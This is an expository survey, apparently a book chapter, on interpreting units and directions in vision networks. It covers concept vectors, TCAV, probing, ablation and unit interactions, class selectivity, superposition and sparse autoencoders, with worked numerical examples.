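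The number of Rosetta neurons also grew more slowly than the models, roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. With a power of 0.6, a network with ten times as many neurons would have about four times as many Rosetta neurons, so their share would fall by 60 per cent. Dravid and colleagues explain this with a model in which the most useful features get their own units and the rest are mixed together. Larger networks would then have more units that people can interpret singly, but those units would make up a smaller share of the network. The evidence for exclusivity is only moderate, however, because it comes from top images alone, and AlexNet's monarch unit would easily pass the same test.

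### Concept vectors

If a concept needs several units, the weights that Net2Vec learns can describe that concept. These weights form a concept vector, with one entry per filter, which defines a direction in activation space.

These vectors partly support reading single units. For each concept, Fong and Vedaldi compared every filter's own IoU with its weight in the combination, counting negative weights as zero. The two were significantly correlated for 47 per cent of concepts in the first layer and 82 per cent in the fifth. The filters that Network Dissection would match with "dog" thus tend to contribute most to the dog vector. With 256 filters, however, a correlation of only about 0.16 is enough for significance. Setting negative weights to zero also leaves out the filters whose activation counts against the concept, and a list of the concept's best detectors would omit them too.

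Concept vectors can also show how concepts are related. Fong and Vedaldi measured this by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors with the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. In segmentation, the closest concept to "dog" was "cat" (0.81), followed by "horse" (0.73). In classification, it was "muzzle" (0.73), followed by "paw" (0.65). This makes sense because a muzzle is good evidence that a picture contains a dog, but a filter that responds only to muzzles can't outline the whole animal. A concept's vector therefore depends on the task used to learn it as well as on the network.

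Adding and subtracting vectors also sometimes gave sensible results. The closest concept to "grass" minus "green" plus "blue" was "sky", with a similarity of 0.17, and the closest to "tree" minus "wood" was "plant", with a similarity of 0.36. Both similarities are low. Among 682 random vectors with 256 entries, the closest to any given vector would typically have a similarity of about 0.2, so 0.17 is unimpressive by itself. The result is interesting because "sky" came first, but a few well-chosen examples can't establish how often vector arithmetic gives such sensible answers.

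*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) presents testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), a method for checking whether a concept affects a network's answer. To find out whether stripes matter for "zebra", a researcher collects pictures of striped things (30 were enough in one case) and some random pictures, and records a layer's activations for both. The researcher then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector v is perpendicular to the boundary between them and points towards the striped side.

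Let f(x) be the layer's activations for a zebra picture x, and h the function that later layers use to compute the zebra score from them. The sensitivity of the score to stripes is the rate at which it changes as the activations move a tiny distance along v:

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra pictures for which S(x) is positive. A score of 0.9 means that a small step towards "striped" would raise the zebra score for 90 per cent of those pictures. The TCAV score uses only the sign of S(x), so a negligible positive effect counts as much as a large one.

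A concept vector can be meaningless, because a linear classifier with thousands of weights can separate almost any two small sets of pictures. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and reject the concept unless the scores differ consistently from 0.5. In GoogLeNet, this test removed spurious high scores for "dotted" in zebras, and "striped" ranked as the most important texture. The method also showed that the "apron" category was sensitive to a concept vector for women, although no one had trained the network to recognise gender.

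### Whether the network uses what a probe finds

Net2Vec and TCAV both rely on linear probes. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the shortcomings of probes when applied to language models. The main objection is that a probe may detect information the network doesn't use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of information left over from earlier processing that later layers never access. Similarly, Fong and Vedaldi's training might have assembled a combination of 50 filters that detects dogs but that AlexNet itself never computes. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) explains that a large probe may also learn the task itself, in which case its accuracy reflects the probe more than the representation.

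Net2Vec partly answers the second worry, because its probes are only weighted sums with one weight per filter. The first worry is harder to answer, but it applies to single units too. A filter with a high IoU for "dog" might have no influence on the network's output, so the worry gives no reason to prefer single units. It does mean that Net2Vec shows where information about a concept is available, but not how the network represents the concept when it computes its output.

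TCAV addresses the objection by measuring a concept's effect on the output. Kim and colleagues tested it in a case where they had a good idea of the right answer. They trained four networks to recognise zebras, cabs and cucumbers in pictures with captions, and varied how often a random word replaced the correct caption. They then removed the captions, so a network that stayed accurate must have been relying on the picture. For cabs, all four stayed accurate, and TCAV gave the picture a higher score than the caption. For cucumbers, the less reliable the captions in training, the more accurate the network was without them, and the higher TCAV scored the picture. By comparison, people who looked at saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect the output, correctly identified whether the picture or the caption was more important only 52 per cent of the time.

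However, a concept vector, like a unit, can represent more than one concept. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) trained a network on synthetic pictures in which triangles were the only red shapes. In the TCAV results, red appeared to matter for the category "striped triangles", along with stripes and triangles, because the vectors for "red" and "triangle" had become similar. The network classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test correctly, so the researchers think it probably didn't use redness. Perfect accuracy shows that the network didn't need redness, but it could still have treated red as extra evidence of a triangle. Even when the pictures contained every combination of colour and shape, the vector for "red" also encoded "not blue" and "not green".

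Nicolson and colleagues also found that they could detect stripes with more than 96 per cent accuracy in every layer they tested of a ResNet-50. But their TCAV results indicated that stripes made "tiger" and "leopard" more likely only in a late layer. They suspect that the layers represent different aspects of stripes. They recommend testing a concept in several layers and checking how similar its vector is to those of related concepts.

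A more direct approach is to remove the information and see whether the network behaves differently. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed information about properties such as a word's part of speech from BERT, a language model. A probe's accuracy in detecting a property did not correlate with how much the property mattered for predicting words.

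## Whether the effects of units can be separated

Elazar and colleagues found that a property can be easy to detect in BERT and still matter little for the output. Similarly, a single unit's label describes the images that activate it, but the unit's effect on the output depends on what later layers do with the activation. A unit correctly labelled "bed" might raise the score for "bedroom", lower it, or have no influence on it. Explaining a network's behaviour unit by unit therefore requires both a label and an effect for every unit, and the separate effects must sum to the combined effect.

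### Removing one unit, then two

Researchers usually measure a unit's effect by ablation. They hold its activation at a fixed value, most often zero, and see how much worse the network does. Let Y(S) be the network's performance without the units in a set S, such as its score for a class or its accuracy. The effect of removing S is

D(S) = Y(no units removed) − Y(S),

and the interaction of units i and j is the drop from removing both, minus the two separate drops:

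I(i, j) = D(i and j) − D(i) − D(j).

Suppose that units u₁ and u₂ both have an activation of 1, and that a class score depends on them in one of these ways:

| Class score | Drop without u₁ | Drop without u₂ | Drop without both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ + u₂ | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| max(u₁, u₂) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| min(u₁, u₂) | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

If the score is max(u₁, u₂), either unit can replace the other. Testing them separately would suggest that neither matters, although the whole score depends on them. If the score is min(u₁, u₂), both units are necessary, and adding their separate effects counts the same loss twice. A network can easily compute such functions. For example, it can compute the maximum with a single ReLU, as u₁ + ReLU(u₂ − u₁).

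In GPT-2, an early language model, some components can partly compensate for the removal of others, so their separate effects don't add up to their joint effect. In one task, the model has to complete a sentence with the right name. Three attention heads, which are components that move information between words, play a large part in choosing the name, and eight others act as backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that removing the three main heads reduces the model's margin in favour of the right name by only 0.28, from 2.57. Removing all eleven reduces it by 1.30, almost twice the sum of their separate effects, 0.67.

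*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that the effect of removing a set of components is the sum of their separate effects plus one interaction term for every subset of two or more components. Three units have four interaction terms (three pairs and the triple), and twenty have more than a million. For units in the same layer, the interaction terms are all zero if the later layers simply add up the units' contributions.

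Disentangling a representation does not guarantee that the effects of its units can be separated. Vaidyanathan and colleagues' evidence includes 129 small transformers that a compiler built from known programs, giving each program variable its own subspace. In 99 of these, components had practically no interaction with the rest of the network. In the other 30, some components did interact with it, which can happen when a later step compares two variables.

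### Class selectivity and overall damage

The dispute about ablation in vision networks began with Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*. They removed units from a small network trained on MNIST digits, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, and a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 object categories. They set the removed units to zero. (Setting them to their average activation, which sounds gentler, did more damage in the CIFAR-10 networks.)

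In one experiment, researchers removed more and more units in random order. Networks that had to memorise random labels lost accuracy sooner than networks trained on true labels. Among 200 CIFAR-10 networks trained on true labels, the five that did best on new images also withstood the removals better than the five that did worst. Networks that generalise well thus seem to rely less on any small group of units.

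Morcos and colleagues then asked whether the units that respond mainly to one class are the important ones. They measured a unit's class selectivity as

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is its average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average for all other classes. A unit that responds only to frogs scores 1. A unit that responds equally to CIFAR-10's six kinds of animal, and to none of its four kinds of vehicle, scores only (1 − 5/9)/(1 + 5/9) = 0.29. Yet it is a perfect animal detector, and it carries more information about the class than the frog unit does (0.97 bit against 0.47).

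Selectivity was a poor guide to importance. Its correlation with the damage from removing a unit was 0.095 in the MNIST network and −0.428 in the CIFAR-10 networks, where removing selective units tended to do less harm. Early layers accounted for most of that negative correlation. In the ImageNet network, selective units were no more important than others. Morcos and colleagues got similar results with mutual information, which would also favour the animal unit. They suggested that highly selective units might even be harmful, and that studying them to interpret networks may be misleading. But they noted that they had tested selectivity only for classes, not for other features.

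### Damage to particular classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) showed in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that averages over all classes can hide large effects. They removed single units from AlexNet and ResNet-18 networks and measured the accuracy for each class. In an AlexNet trained on scenes, removing a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but lowered accuracy by 23 points for youth hostels and 15 points for bedrooms. With 365 classes, a 23-point loss in one class lowers the average by 0.06 of a point. For more than half of the units in the fifth convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy by over 10 points in at least one class. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy for the waterfall class by 50 points.

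In the same AlexNet, removing a more selective unit did less damage to overall accuracy, as Morcos and colleagues had found, but more damage to the class it affected most, which largely settles the apparent contradiction.

Picking the worst of 365 drops exaggerates the damage, because with only 200 test images per class, some large drops will be noise. Zhou and colleagues compared the units with random directions by rotating the layer, setting one rotated coordinate to zero and rotating the activations back. The worst drops were smaller than for the original units, even though noise could inflate them in the same way. The unit axes therefore differ from random directions in their effects as well as in the labels they match.

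Labels also help to predict effects. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict which class's accuracy would fall most when a unit was removed, based on how well the unit overlapped with each of Network Dissection's concepts. For units from two networks left out of the training, it was right 39 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.3 per cent for random guessing. This is good evidence that units' labels are connected to their roles, although the classifier still chose the wrong class for most units.

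*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* extends the test to groups of units. The network was a VGG-16 trained on 365 kinds of scene, with 512 units in its last convolutional layer. For each kind of scene, the researchers ranked the units by how much removing each one alone damaged performance. They then removed groups of units and tested the network on new images, half of which showed that kind of scene, so guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy.

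| Units removed | Accuracy for "ski resort" | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The top four units detect snow, mountains, houses and trees, which makes sense for a ski resort. The pattern was similar for other classes. Removing the 20 most important units for a class left an average accuracy of 53.0 per cent on that class, while removing the other 492 lowered accuracy by an average of only 3.6 points.

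These figures also allow a rough check for interactions between the two groups. Removing the 20 units lowers accuracy by 27.9 points and removing the other 492 lowers it by 3.7, a total of 31.6. Removing all 512 would reduce accuracy to chance, a loss of 31.4 points, so the two groups hardly interact by this measure. The check can't detect whether the snow and mountain units interact, because both belong to the same group.

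Accuracy is also an awkward measure for this purpose because it can't fall much below 50 per cent in this test. If each of the 20 units alone accounted for a 2-point drop, their separate effects would add up to 40 points, which is more than accuracy can fall. The units would then appear to interact even if their contributions to the class score added up perfectly.

Adversarial attacks provide evidence without removing units. The researchers altered a ski-resort photograph, too slightly for people to notice, until the network classified it as a bedroom. The changes reduced the activations of units for snow, mountains, houses and trees and increased those of units for beds, heads and sofas. Across 1,000 attacked images, the units whose activations changed most were those that ablation had identified as important for the original class and the new one.

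### Switching units on in an image generator

Unlike a classifier, an image generator produces a picture, starting from a list of random numbers. Its units are active before the picture exists, so labelling a unit "tree" means that trees tend to appear where the unit is active. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* reports experiments that test whether such units cause the trees, using a generator trained on photographs of churches.

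Removing the 20 units that best matched trees reduced the area covered by trees by 53.3 per cent across 10,000 pictures. The buildings stayed as they were, and walls and windows appeared where trees had hidden them. This is a very clean separation of effects, but almost half of the tree area remained, so other units must also help to produce trees.

Switching units on gave a less tidy result. The researchers set 20 door units to a high activation at one position at a time. In a wall, this produced a door whose size and style suited the building, and it worked especially well where there was already a window. In a tree or the sky, the same activations almost never produced a door. The effect of the door units therefore depends on the units that represent the surroundings, whereas an additive effect would add the same amount of door everywhere. This dependence makes the pictures more realistic,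 but it means that what the door units do can't be described separately from their surroundings.

To study the units in a classifier, Wehrheim, Osuna-Vargas and Kaschube (2024), in *Linking in Style*, learn a linear map from the activations in its second-to-last layer to the inputs of an image generator. They then change one unit's activation, map the new activations to the generator and see how the image changes. Because the map is linear, a given change in one unit shifts the generator's input by the same amount regardless of the other units' activations. Any interaction between units visible in the images therefore comes from the generator, and the method can't show how the classifier itself combines its units.

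### Training for and against class selectivity

Ablation removes a unit from a network whose weights developed with that unit in place. It cannot show whether the network needed to develop such a unit at all. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, changed the training instead. They used

loss = classification error − α × (average class selectivity),

where the average covers all the convolutional units, layer by layer. A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. They trained 20 networks for each setting.

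For a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the results were:

| α | Average selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 0.35 | 51.6% |
| −1 | 0.22 | 53.6% |
| −3 | 0.12 | about the same as ordinary training |
| 5 | higher than in ordinary training | about 25% |

A moderate penalty on selectivity improved accuracy by two points, and even the smallest reward for selectivity reduced it. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, Leavitt and Morcos could reduce average selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without affecting accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of about two points.

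To check whether the penalty had merely moved selectivity from single units to combinations of units, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the weighted combinations with the highest class selectivity. These also became less selective as the penalty increased, so such a move can't fully explain why single units became less selective. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the best combinations stayed about as selective as before, presumably because the network still had to separate the classes by the end.

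These experiments show that convolutional networks can classify images well with far less class selectivity than they normally develop. An ordinary network may still use its selective units, and Zhou and colleagues' bed unit is direct evidence that some networks do.

The results are also less informative about concepts other than classes. A snow unit could respond only to snow and still have modest class selectivity, like the animal unit, because snow appears in several kinds of scene. A network could therefore lower its average selectivity by replacing class detectors with detectors for parts and materials that many classes share. Leavitt and Morcos did not measure whether this happened. It is a less likely explanation for their networks with almost no class selectivity. A wheel detector has to respond more to cars than to frogs on average, so those networks can't have many such detectors.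 They could still have detectors for concepts that are equally common in every class, such as edge orientations, and the argument applies only to networks trained with a strong incentive to avoid selective units.

*ReMem* (2025) reports that, in the last blocks of vision transformers, the ten neurons with the most influence on the output were highly predictive of the class. Ten neurons are too few to establish a general correlation, but the weak link between selectivity and importance in older convolutional networks may not hold for transformers.

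### Units in vision transformers and CLIP

Removing one neuron from CLIP's vision transformer often has little effect, because many neurons represent the same concept and others make up for the loss. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, therefore follow a neuron's influence along a single route, through the later attention heads and straight to the output. In simplified form, neuron n contributes to the output for image x

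φₙ(x) = Σ (activation of n at patch i) × (attention of head h to patch i) × (a fixed vector for n and h),

summed over all patches i and later heads h.

They tested this on zero-shot classification, in which CLIP matches images to the names of classes. Accuracy was 29.6 per cent when they replaced the contributions of all the neurons in one layer with their averages, and 52.3 per cent when they replaced the activations themselves and let the later layers respond. The difference suggests how much the second method, ordinary ablation, can understate what neurons do.

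The contributions in this formula add up by design, but each one depends on the attention weights, which depend on the rest of the image and therefore on other neurons. The sum is correct for a given image, but it doesn't predict what would happen if changing one neuron also changed the attention. Gandelsman and colleagues found that each neuron's contribution was significant for fewer than 2 per cent of images and pointed mostly in one direction. That direction often corresponded to several unrelated concepts, such as ships and cars. They used these mixtures to generate pictures that CLIP misclassified, which confirms that the mixtures affect its classifications.

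*Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) finds that, in ResNet-based versions of CLIP, a neuron's contribution has a single direction only when the neuron is paired with a particular attention head. Even assigning one direction to each neuron is therefore too simple, because the neuron's effect depends on which head receives its activation.

Removing a unit can also seem to do less harm for a reason other than backups. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues from experiments on language models that some later units constantly oppose earlier ones, and that removing the earlier unit simply ends this opposition. Suppose unit A adds 10 to a score and a later unit B subtracts 40 per cent of A's contribution, leaving 6. Removing A lowers the score by 6 instead of 10, removing B raises it by 4, and removing both lowers it by 6. The separate effects add up to a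 drop of only 2, so the interaction is 4, even though every step is linear. Units in different layers can therefore interact without a ReLU between them.

Some important units don't seem to represent anything in the image. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, studied a few neurons in OpenCLIP that produce extremely large activation vectors at certain patches, usually in plain parts of the background. These vectors lose the details of their own patch and carry information about the whole image. Setting the neurons to zero reduced zero-shot accuracy by about 20 per cent. But when the researchers moved the large activations to an extra vector outside the image, accuracy stayed at 71.3 per cent, the same as the unaltered model's. The network evidently needs the large activations, but they don't have to be in the background patches. Someone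 who saw only the patches that activate such a neuron might well label it "plain background" and get its role wrong.

Ablation can also do damage just by disturbing the network at a sensitive point. In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) control for this by comparing the removal of each block with a disturbance of the same size whose values are shuffled among the channels. In DeiT-Small, a standard vision transformer, real removals lowered performance by up to 4.2 points more than shuffled ones, so the content of those blocks mattered. In a small version of MambaVision, which combines attention with another kind of layer, the average difference was close to zero. Yet removing all the blocks of one type from MambaVision models lowered performance by 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the drops from removing each block separately. Blocks are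 much larger than units, but ablating units could also do damage through disturbance alone, and the effects of ablating them separately might not add up to the effect of ablating them together.

Broader functions are sometimes easier to separate. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) reports on two models that describe images in words. Masking influential neurons in the vision encoder made the text match the image less well but left it about as fluent. The researchers masked these neurons in steps of 500, so the result concerns large groups.

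### When separate effects can be added

The ablation experiments support claims such as "removing this unit costs this network 23 points on youth hostels". A claim like this is local. It holds for one network and one class, with a particular method of removal and all the other units in place. Adding it to a similar claim about another unit requires a further experiment in which both are absent. (The same applies to directions learned by sparse autoencoders, which *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) removes in place of units.)

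A layer of 512 units has 130,816 pairs, and testing all of them for every class would take a lot of work. Removing a chosen group together and comparing the damage with the sum of the separate effects takes much less. The units interact if the two differ, but they may also interact if the two agree, because positive and negative interactions can cancel out. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found, for instance, that removing all 144 of GPT-2's attention heads reduced its margin on the name task by 3.68, less than the 4.7 from removing 26 of them. Testing several smaller subsets of the group as well would make such cancellation easier to detect.

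## Superposition and the search for better units than neurons

Single units often carry several concepts, and few are enough on their own to detect even one. Perhaps a factorised reading is still possible, but neurons are the wrong pieces to read. On this view, each activation vector is a sum of directions with separate meanings, which could be interpreted one at a time once found. Elhage and colleagues expect this to hold for most networks. They suggest that the directions often don't align with the unit axes because there are too many for each to have its own unit.

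### Three features in two dimensions

A unit is polysemantic if it responds strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts, such as doughnuts and carrots. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a layer stores more features than it has units. The features then can't all have their own units, or even have directions that are all at right angles to one another.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, work through a very small case with three features and two units. The features' directions are 120 degrees apart:

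d₁ = (0, 1), d₂ = (0.87, −0.5), d₃ = (−0.87, −0.5)

If the features have strengths x₁, x₂ and x₃ in an image, the activation vector is x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + x₃d₃. The next layer can estimate a feature's strength by projecting the two units' activations onto that feature's direction. But the cosine of the 120-degree angle between directions is −0.5, so each active feature also subtracts half its strength from the other two estimates. A ReLU then sets any negative estimate to zero.

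| Features present at strength 1 | Activation vector | Three readings | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (0, 1) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | (0.87, 0.5) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one feature present, the ReLU removes the interference completely. With two, the right features remain, but at half strength. With all three, they cancel out, and the layer gives the same output as for an image with none of them.

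Superposition therefore works well only if the features are sparse. Suppose each of the three is present in half of all images, independently of the others. Then 57 per cent of the images with any feature have at least two, and the readings for those images are wrong. If each feature is present in only 5 per cent of images, that figure drops to about 5 per cent.

Elhage and colleagues found that small networks can store more features than they have dimensions when the features are often absent. They trained networks to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network represented the two most important ones in a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the network stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

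Larger layers have far more room for superposition, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of units. Elhage and colleagues suggest that a real network may be a noisy imitation of a much larger, sparser network in which every feature has its own unit. Unit-by-unit reading would work on that imaginary network. But their evidence comes from tiny networks and synthetic data, and they say it is very unclear how much of it applies to real networks.

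### Other reasons for polysemantic units

Polysemantic units don't prove that a layer uses superposition. The toy layer for cats, cars and horses had three units for three concepts, enough for one concept each, yet every unit responded to two because the layer's axes didn't line up with the concepts. Polysemantic units can also arise by accident. Cui and colleagues cite work by Lecomte and others showing that noise in the activations, or a training penalty that encourages sparsity, can produce them even when there are enough units.

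A third possibility is that many of these units aren't polysemantic. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) mention Cammarata's argument that such neurons often detect a single coherent pattern. They treat polysemanticity as relative to human vocabulary: the set of images that activate a unit is itself a concept, and the unit looks mixed only if people have no word for that set. The AlexNet filter for the torsos of pastoral animals may well be an example.

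These explanations call for different remedies. If the axes are misplaced, a better set of N directions is enough to describe a layer of N units. If the layer uses superposition, it represents more than N features, so N directions are too few. If a unit detects a single pattern that we have no name for, splitting it up would make the account worse.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for the directions without being told what any of them should mean. It is a network with one hidden layer, usually much wider than the layer it describes. For an activation vector h, it computes

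z = ReLU(Wₑh + bₑ) and ĥ = W_d z + b_d.

The first step, the encoder, turns h into a list z of non-negative numbers, one for each entry in the dictionary. The second, the decoder, rebuilds the activation vector by adding up the dictionary's directions (the columns of W_d), each multiplied by its number in z. Training adjusts both sets of weights and constants to minimise

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ·(sum of the entries of z).

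The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt vector. The second penalises activity, so the SAE learns to rebuild each vector from a few entries.

Suppose the dictionary consists of the three directions at 120 degrees, the encoder uses the same weights, the constants are zero and λ is 0.1. For the activation vector h = (0.1, 0.9), the calculation runs as follows:

1. The weighted sums along the three directions are 0.9, −0.36 and −0.54.
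2. ReLU turns them into z = (0.9, 0, 0).
3. The decoder computes 0.9·d₁ = (0, 0.9).
4. The squared error is 0.1² = 0.01 and the penalty is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the loss is 0.10.

The SAE has represented the vector with a single entry and lost a little detail. It could lower the loss further by reducing that entry from 0.9 to 0.85, because the penalty would fall by 0.005 and the error would rise by only 0.0025. In general, the penalty makes the entries too small. TopK SAEs avoid this problem by dropping the penalty, keeping the k largest entries and setting the rest to zero.

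An SAE with exactly the right dictionary can still give the wrong feature strengths. Cui and colleagues analysed a simplified SAE with no constants or penalty, whose encoder and decoder share their weights. When the true features form polygons like the one above, the true directions minimise the error. But if the three features have strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the SAE gives 0.3, 0 and 0. In another example, the first feature has a dimension to itself and the other two point in opposite directions. True strengths of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8 become 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the strongest feature no longer ranks first. They prove that the SAE exactly recovers the features when they are so sparse that almost no two occur together. An SAE with separate encoder weights might do better, but the feature directions would still overlap.

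Several older methods also find directions without labels:

| Method | Directions it finds | How many it can find in N dimensions | Active for one image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal components analysis | Uncorrelated directions of greatest variance | At most N | Nearly all |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) | Directions without negative weights, which add up and never cancel | Any number, usually fewer than N | Often many |
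| K-means | Centres of clusters of activation vectors | Any number | One |
| SAE | Directions whose sparse sums rebuild the vectors | Any number, usually several times N | A few |

K-means is like an SAE that can use only one entry at a time. It can have more clusters than the layer has units, but a picture of a lamp beside a bed has to go in the lamp cluster, the bed cluster, or a new cluster for the combination. An SAE can use one entry for the lamp and another for the bed. NMF can also add up parts, but its basic form doesn't require it to use only a few of them.

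The DUNE method takes a more conservative approach and splits only the troublesome units. The new units add up exactly to the original one, so unlike an SAE, DUNE leaves no reconstruction error. However, because it starts from a single unit, it is less suited to finding a concept spread thinly across many.

### Clusters against neurons

Klindt and colleagues made an early comparison of several of these methods on a vision network. They scored a direction u with an interpretability index,

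II(u) = average similarity between the five images with the highest f(x)·u,

and measured similarity with LPIPS, which compares how another trained network represents the two images.

To check that LPIPS agrees with human judgement, they had a program take the test in which people choose the image that activates a unit more. The program picked the image that LPIPS rated most similar to any of the unit's strongest examples. They measured its agreement with people by the area under a curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement. The AUC reached only 0.71 in the early layers of a ResNet-50 and was lower in later ones, so they applied the index only to an early layer. The check is also indirect, because the ResNet-50 they then studied was trained on CIFAR-10, whereas the one in the human test was trained on ImageNet.

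In that layer, which has 256 units, K-means directions had a higher average index than the neurons, principal components, NMF directions or SAE directions. The K-means average was −0.0159, compared with −0.0188 for the SAE's best setting, on an arbitrary scale where higher is better. The SAE's directions scored higher than the neurons. K-means found clearer directions even among the 128 neurons with the lowest scores.

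Some of the clearest directions combined only two neurons. In the toy layer, for example, the sum of the first two units is 8 for a cat but only 4 for a car or a horse, so the top images are all cats. Klindt and colleagues found that neurons with a low index improved most when combined with the right neuron, while adding any other neuron to a clear one tended to make it less clear. The neurons in the best pairs were not always correlated.

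K-means scored higher than the SAE, but there are two reasons to give that result less weight. First, K-means groups images with similar activation vectors. In an early layer such images tend to look alike, and the index gives high scores to images that look alike. A direction for vertical edges could represent a single concept and still score badly, because its top images might show a fence, a tower and a zebra. Second, the SAE was trained on only 50,000 activation vectors, each averaged over all the positions in an image, which mixes together whatever appears in different places.

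Klindt and colleagues also had evidence besides the index. When they repeated the program's test with images from the middle of each direction's range, the clusters were still more predictable than the neurons. The advantage was largest when the program used colour and smallest when it used the images' class labels.

These results show that some directions are better than the unit axes, but they don't show that the layer uses superposition. The average index was about the same for 128, 256 and 512 clusters. If the layer had many more features than units, one might expect the index to be higher with twice as many directions as units, or at least lower with half as many. The advantage over neurons also appeared in an untrained network. Training did change the kind of similarity. Colour best predicted the responses in the untrained network, while class labels predicted them better in the trained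 one.

### Dictionaries for InceptionV1

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained SAEs on five early layers of GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1. Each SAE was trained on about five billion activation vectors, each taken at a single position, and had two to eight times as many entries as its layer had units. Researchers had already studied these layers neuron by neuron, in enough detail to list the neurons they could not explain.

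One neuron that earlier researchers could not categorise contributed to several SAE features, including detectors for brightness gradients at various angles and for colour contrast. Another neuron responded to boundaries, most strongly when one side was furry. The SAE separated it into a detector for boundaries in general and one for furry boundaries.

The network also has a well-known family of neurons that each detect curves at a particular angle, with gaps at some angles. Gorton used synthetic curves to test the SAE's features over a range of angles and radii. Some features closely matched the known neurons. Others filled several of the gaps, so the network had represented those curves without a separate neuron for them.

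The clearest case of splitting is a neuron that responds to curves at two very different angles. The SAE split it mainly into three features, one for each curve and one for both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the SAE and trained two more SAEs with a stronger sparsity penalty. As the penalty increased, the double-curve feature weakened and the two single-curve features grew stronger. This supports the suspicion, but it also means the experimenter's choice of penalty partly determines which features appear.

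Gorton looked at images from ten intervals across each feature's range, which guards against being misled by the top images alone. But Gorton presents the results as examples rather than as a systematic test, so we can't infer from them what share of neurons an SAE would clarify. The network also processes images in parallel branches, and the SAEs for two of the layers covered only one branch. A later SAE covered all the branches, and many of its features were spread across them. Even the feature most concentrated in the curve detectors' branch had only about 80 per cent of its positive weight there. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, has since used SAEs to study how the branches specialise in later layers.

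Filling the gaps may not be progress. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) argues that the neurons and the SAE features both break up a single continuous variable, the curve's orientation. If so, a larger set of detectors would divide orientation more finely without making the description truer.

### Scores for CLIP and DINO

More recent work applies SAEs mainly to vision transformers. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* attributes the SAEs' gains in single-concept features mainly to sparsity and wider dictionaries. The best results came from Matryoshka SAEs, which are trained to reconstruct the activations from the first part of the dictionary alone and also from successively larger parts. A large human study supported the paper's similarity score, which compares images by their embeddings in a separate vision model.

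Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, found a serious weakness in that score. Some models give all images similar embeddings. The average cosine similarity between two images was 0.52 for CLIP, 0.33 for BLIP2 (another image-text model) and only 0.07 for DINOv3, which was trained on images alone. Even a random collection of images would look fairly coherent when scored with CLIP. It is therefore risky to compare scores computed with different embedding models, but safer to compare neurons and SAE features using the same one, because the inflation affects both.

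Their own score uses no outside model. For each pair of images that activate a feature, the number of SAE features active in both is divided by the number active in at least one. If one image activates features for wings, beaks and sky, and the other for wings, beaks and grass, the pair scores 2/4 = 0.5. A feature's score is the average over many such pairs. The gap between SAEs trained on different models narrowed considerably under this measure. The measure also exposed some mixed features. One DINOv3 feature, which responded to animals, textures, boats and food, scored only 0.05, although the embedding-based score ranked it above a feature that mixed islands with musical instruments.

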